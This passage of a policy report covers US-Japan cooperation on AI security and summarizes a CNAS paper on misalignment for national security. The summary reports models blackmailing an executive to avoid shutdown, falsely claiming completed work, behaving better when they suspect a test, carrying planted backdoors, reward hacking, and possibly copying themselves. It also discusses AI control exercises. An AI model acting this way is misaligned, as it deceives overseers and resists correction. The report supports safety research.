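The foundation has not confirmed the connection, however. It gave the 2024 paper and the July 2026 paper on alignment the same titles as the meetings behind them, but no listed meeting shares the title of the May paper. The May paper also took longer, appearing almost five months after the symposium, by which time Schoff had left his staff post for a non-resident fellowship. He could have drawn on the trip, the two Washington roundtables of 2025, or all three.

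Sasakawa USA lists this paper, like the earlier one, without a summary. Schoff's 2024 title refers to technology to improve "AI security", which usually means protecting the AI system. His 2026 title adds policy and refers instead to "national security", the protection of the country. Two titles are weak evidence that his argument changed, but such a change would fit the change in speakers.

### From laboratory researchers to policy specialists

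| | July 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the symposium | Adversarial AI, disinformation and cyber threats | Risks from frontier AI |
| American panelists' employers | Homeland Security; Livermore, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories | Nuclear Threat Initiative; MITRE; RAND |
| Serving US officials on the panel | One | None |
| Known Japanese partners | PwC Japan, NICT, RCAST | RCAST |
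| Schoff's paper | October 4, 2024 | May 5, 2026 (probably) |

The change in panelists may matter more than the change in subject. A serving official can take a Japanese suggestion back to her department, and a laboratory researcher can describe what happened when her team attacked a particular model. Kusnezov had been a senior leader at Homeland Security and could probably speak more freely than Henninger, but he could no longer act on the department's behalf. Dotter was the only 2025 panelist with an engineering post.

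The second panel was still close to government, since MITRE and RAND do much of their research for federal agencies. The organizers gave no reason for the different mix. A new administration had taken office in Washington between the trips, which may have made it harder to bring officials and laboratory staff. The organizers may also have wanted people who could talk about biology, diplomacy and future systems.

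The organizers' goals for cooperation became more specific. In 2024 they proposed discussing "the future of Japan-US cooperation" on AI without saying what that cooperation should involve. In 2025 they asked how the two countries could establish shared standards, strengthen resilience, and balance innovation against risk.

### Who would set a shared standard

The shared standard is the easiest of these proposals to follow because it would require specific actions from identifiable organizations. The two countries would have to agree on which attacks and failures to test for, run comparable tests, and accept each other's results. A company could then test a model once and sell it in both markets, and an American military office could rely on a Japanese test report.

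Sasakawa USA can argue for such a standard but has no power to set one. In Japan, much of the work would fall to the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body set up in 2024. An organization chart from Japan AISI (2026) shows 13 ministries and agencies around it, from the Digital Agency to the Ministry of Defense, along with research bodies that include NICT and RIKEN, Japan's large natural-science institute. That breadth would help if civilian and military buyers used the same tests, but it also means consulting many offices. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

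NICT, the foundation's partner from the first trip, has done some of the groundwork. According to NICT's *Center for Research on AI Security and Technology Evolution* page, its AI security center, CREATE, works on protecting AI systems, using AI to protect networks, and making AI more trustworthy. An NICT brochure describes CREATE's platform for testing generative AI, which puts a model through attack scenarios such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract private information, and uses benchmarks to evaluate how it behaves. If an American institute ran the same scenarios, the two countries would have the beginnings of a common test. NICT also reports that CREATE has started joint research with American research institutions and universities.

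On January 22, 2026, less than six weeks after the RCAST symposium, CREATE held its first international workshop, in Washington. NICT (2026) counted about 50 participants, eight talks and 12 posters. The speakers came from NICT, MITRE, Google, Cisco, the Japanese company KDDI Research and three American universities. At least three of the talks were about using AI to defend networks, which is useful but does not lead to a standard for AI systems themselves. The posters were perhaps more relevant to such a standard, since three of the 15 presenters belonged to an AI quality management group at AIST, Japan's national institute for industrial technology.

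Takeshi Takahashi, head of CREATE, said he wanted to build a lasting platform for joint research and information sharing. NICT's account mentions no agreement on common tests, and none of the eight speakers came from J-AISI or CAISI.

There is also little sign that Sasakawa USA helped bring this about. NICT's account of the workshop does not mention the foundation, and no one from a US national laboratory spoke, although laboratory researchers had been central to the 2024 exchange. MITRE sent speakers to both the December symposium and the January workshop, but it sent different engineers to each, and it is an obvious organization to invite to an AI security event. The contacts NICT made in July 2024 may have been useful to it later, but CREATE has its own office in Washington and can find American partners without an introduction.

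## Washington roundtables on AI governance and alignment, 2025 and 2026

A shared standard for testing AI would need the support of J-AISI and CAISI, and in 2025 both governments were changing the policies that the two institutes serve. The NEXT Alliance Initiative held a roundtable on those changes in June 2025, followed in November 2025 by one on US state AI laws and in June 2026 by one on AI alignment.

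### June 2025: AI policy under new governments

More than 20 officials and specialists attended the June 24 roundtable, "New Directions Under New Administrations for the US and Japan". Sasakawa USA said its purpose was to discuss how each country's approach to AI safety and security was changing, look for areas of joint work and "help mitigate areas of divergence". Schoff and Hannah Williams, a summer intern, wrote the event summary, published on July 17.

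Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had dropped the word "safety" from CAISI's name. CAISI was still responsible for testing models with developers who agreed to it, and it still had no power to block a release. But the department told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. A month after the roundtable, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, the plan made American dominance in AI a national security imperative and emphasized easing regulations that might hinder it.

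Japan had less regulation to undo because it had never relied on strict rules. The government publishes voluntary guidelines for companies, and the new AI Promotion Act has no direct penalties. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, warns that people sometimes mistake this for a hands-off policy. Japan has put much of its effort into international agreements instead. As host of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced 11 guiding principles for organizations that develop advanced AI.

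J-AISI fits this approach. The government's 2024 innovation strategy made it Japan's central institution for AI safety, but its job is to study and promote methods and standards for evaluating AI, not to punish anyone. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

The two governments therefore disagreed less about regulation than CAISI's new name might suggest. They differed more over what safety includes. In its 2025 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety as a "human-centric" condition that includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency. CAISI's new instructions were mostly about security. Joint work on jailbreaks or cyberattacks would suit both institutes, but they would find it much harder to agree on a common test for fairness.

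In 2024 the United States and Japan published two crosswalks, documents that match the terms and requirements in one country's AI guidance with those in the other's. A company that has followed the American guidance can use a crosswalk to see how much of the Japanese guidance it has already met. The Japan AI Safety Institute listed both in January 2025 among its work with the United States. But a crosswalk is useful only while neither text changes much, and the Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation from the American framework. Disinformation had been a main subject of the initiative's Tokyo symposium a year earlier.

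### November 2025: the laws of US states

The next roundtable, on November 5, was about AI regulation by US states. The organizers wanted to use recent publications to assess the main issues and how the states' actions fit with US security concerns, including competition with China. Sasakawa USA does not name the publications or the participants in its description of the event.

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for several years. In September, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the law affects models that people use worldwide.

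A Japanese company that sells an AI service in a US state has to comply with that state's law unless Congress or a court overrides it, even if the US and Japanese governments have agreed to avoid new rules. A federal agency can't promise that a state won't regulate the company. Japanese diplomats and defense officials deal with Washington, so they might expect federal policy to decide which rules apply.

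Japanese diplomats had noticed this a year earlier. *The Power of AI* (2024), from the Consulate General of Japan in San Francisco, reports that the consulate held an event on California's AI regulations in October 2024, at which Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and NTT gave presentations. The keynote speaker, state senator Josh Becker, presented his California AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify content their systems have made. California passed the law within six months of Biden and Kishida's April 2024 promise to cooperate on the same problem.

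State law can also affect what Japan knows about the American models it buys. If California makes a developer publish its safety plan, a Japanese ministry can read the plan without asking CAISI for it. If the federal government overrides the state laws without replacing them, the ministry loses that source of information.

Opponents of state AI laws say that American developers can't keep up with rivals in China while following dozens of different rulebooks. Supporters reply that a few disclosure rules cost little compared with chips and electricity, and that customers abroad are more likely to trust a developer that has to report its accidents. How much a law slows companies down probably depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan takes little work for a company that already has one, while having to get a state license for each new model could delay its release everywhere.

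The risk for Japan is that Washington treats any regulation as helping China and expects Japan to do the same. Japan has some bargaining power. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China*, published the month before the roundtable, states Japan's importance in its title. The organizers had good reason to read it, though nothing confirms that they used it.

### June 2026: alignment and national security

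On June 10, 2026, the initiative held a roundtable on AI systems that might cause harm even without attackers or misuse, which had been the subjects of the two Tokyo symposiums. Sasakawa USA describes it as a discussion of "the distinct nature of these potential risks" and what they mean for cooperation in the alliance. It does not name the speakers or give attendance figures.

Schoff's paper, *Allied on AI Assurance: AI Alignment Challenges for U.S. and Japanese National Security*, followed on July 10 under the same title as the meeting. Sasakawa USA's listing, which has no abstract, classifies the paper as commentary and analysis. The foundation had labeled the write-up of the June 2025 roundtable an event summary, so this paper is probably more Schoff's own argument than a record of what the participants said.

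The title closely resembles that of *Off Target*, whose subtitle refers to "AI Alignment Challenges for National Security". Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu had published this CNAS working paper in March 2026. *Off Target* also stresses that the risks of misalignment are distinct. The organizers may well have read it, but Sasakawa USA does not mention it in connection with the meeting, and the paper's recommendations are for American agencies, not Japan. Schoff may or may not share the CNAS argument described below, but it is a useful test of whether misalignment is a separate problem that the allies need to plan for.

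### How misalignment differs from other failures

Armed forces have long experience with unreliable machines. In 1991, a software timing error in an American Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace that error through the program's explicit rules, but they can't do the same with a neural network, which learns its behavior from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numbers.

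Misalignment is a narrower problem than unreliability. A misaligned system may be very competent at pursuing the wrong goal. CNAS gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent always got it. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed the mistake.

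In another experiment, people watched through a camera and rewarded a robotic arm for grasping objects. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Here the reward itself was faulty, because it depended on what the people saw.

Neither case involved an attacker or a user with bad intentions, so misalignment is separate from both of the problems discussed in Tokyo.

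The distinction matters most when someone has to fix the system. Suppose a model that sorts intelligence reports keeps missing troop movements. If the model is not good enough, a more capable one will help. If an enemy has tampered with it, the agency needs to find out how and restore a clean version. But if it has learned to leave out ambiguous reports because analysts give high marks to confident summaries, a more capable model may only get better at writing summaries that analysts like.

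The CNAS paper concedes that the categories overlap. Many tools detect both tampering and misalignment, and a compromised model can behave just like a misaligned one. Some of the paper's evidence also fits both categories. In one experiment it cites, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and found that the hidden behavior survived safety training. Because the researchers planted the behavior on purpose, the experiment is good evidence that bad behavior is hard to remove, but little evidence of how often it arises by itself.

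The evidence from ordinary models is more relevant. OpenAI found that GPT-5, in conversations like those of real users, sometimes fabricated facts or claimed to have done things it hadn't, while its written reasoning indicated that these statements were false. Without that reasoning, a user could not have told a deception from a mistake.

Anthropic also tested whether models would blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and leading models regularly did. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to present so many cues at once. CNAS accepts this but adds that models may also behave better than usual in tests. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved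 more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness.

These points support treating misalignment as a separate problem for anyone who buys or tests AI. The case for doing so is weaker once a system is in use, because a commander who sees a drone do the wrong thing has to stop it whatever the cause.

### Military and intelligence uses

CNAS worries about systems that choose targets, interpret rules of engagement, plan operations or collect intelligence. For example, a planning system might learn to win simulated battles without regard for escalation. In a real crisis, it could recommend a strike that succeeds tactically but widens the war. Conflict also makes hidden faults more likely to appear, since an enemy will try to create situations that the developers never tested.

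Military work also complicates the usual idea of a well-behaved model. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence agency may need one that withholds secrets from a user without clearance or helps to deceive an enemy. The model must do these things only when authorized, which is harder to train and test than a rule against lying.

The most serious cases in the paper involve models with strong hacking skills, which might copy themselves to outside computers, and models that help build other AI systems. A misaligned model could pass on its faults through the training data it writes for a successor. If the successor did the same, an agency could replace its model several times and still have the original problem.

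The Defense Department has accepted some of this risk. Its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in the CNAS paper, concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Japan has no say in that judgment, but if an American planning system gave bad advice in a crisis over Taiwan, Japanese forces and American bases in Japan could be among the first to suffer. Japan also keeps its forces under its own command, so its officers would need some basis for deciding whether to trust a recommendation from an American model.

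### What the two governments have agreed

The allies' most direct agreement on AI assurance came from their defense ministries, which formalized SAMURAI, a joint research project on drones that carry AI, on September 22, 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety*, the two countries are developing "runtime assurance", which lets a drone monitor its own performance and keep operating safely. The results are meant to help them fly these drones alongside their next fighter aircraft.

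A runtime assurance monitor that keeps a drone inside its assigned area works whether the drone's AI is buggy, hacked or misaligned. It will not catch a drone that picks the wrong target within that area unless engineers have also given it a rule about targets. Runtime assurance is also little help with an intelligence summary, which has no equivalent of a safe flight path to check against.

A month later, on October 28, the two governments signed a memorandum on technology during President Trump's visit to Tokyo. It covers AI, quantum computing, fusion energy and other fields. On AI, the governments promised to promote exports and policies that favor innovation, and to have CAISI and J-AISI work together on measurement and standards for AI models. This commitment is the closest they have come to the shared standards that the initiative's organizers put up for discussion in Tokyo that December.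 The organizers were asking how to carry out an idea the governments had already endorsed in principle.

The memorandum gives the institutes a reason to develop common tests but doesn't specify what they should test for. CNAS wants CAISI to add alignment to its areas of focus, including a model's capacity for strategic deception and covert communication. J-AISI could then join in under the existing agreement. If CAISI keeps to cyberattacks and weapons, the two institutes could work together for years without looking at misalignment.

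In 2026 the governments also became partners in the Genesis Mission, a program in which the US Department of Energy uses AI and its laboratories' supercomputers to speed up scientific research. Those laboratories include the three that sent researchers to Tokyo in 2024, so the partnership could bring Japanese scientists together with people who know how to attack and test AI systems. However, a laboratory can use AI to speed up research without studying whether the AI is aligned.

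The governments have been more active on supply chains. Two weeks after the alignment roundtable, Akahori Takeshi, a senior Japanese diplomat, went to Washington for the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to strengthen AI supply chains. Representatives of 35 countries and regions took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In November, Nippon.com reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the allies were planning further work. Secure supply chains can keep an enemy from tampering with chips or software, but they don't protect against a fault that a trusted developer trains into its own model.

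Several of the CNAS recommendations have no counterpart in SAMURAI, the memorandum or the Genesis Mission. One is for "control" exercises, in which an agency assumes that the model is working against its operators. A team of people plays the model, with the same access to email or computer code, and tries to do harm without being caught. The agency then learns whether its safeguards would hold, even if nobody can prove that the model is aligned. Allies could run such an exercise together on a system they share, and the Ministry of Defense is already one of J-AISI's member ministries. Secrecy would be the obstacle, because each side would have to show the other where its safeguards fail.

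Another is for ways to verify how a developer trained a model without exposing its trade secrets. CNAS notes that the United States could then give other countries credible assurances about how it develops AI. Japan would have good reason to ask for these assurances because it depends heavily on American models, and a buyer that can only test the finished product is unlikely to find a fault that stays hidden during tests.
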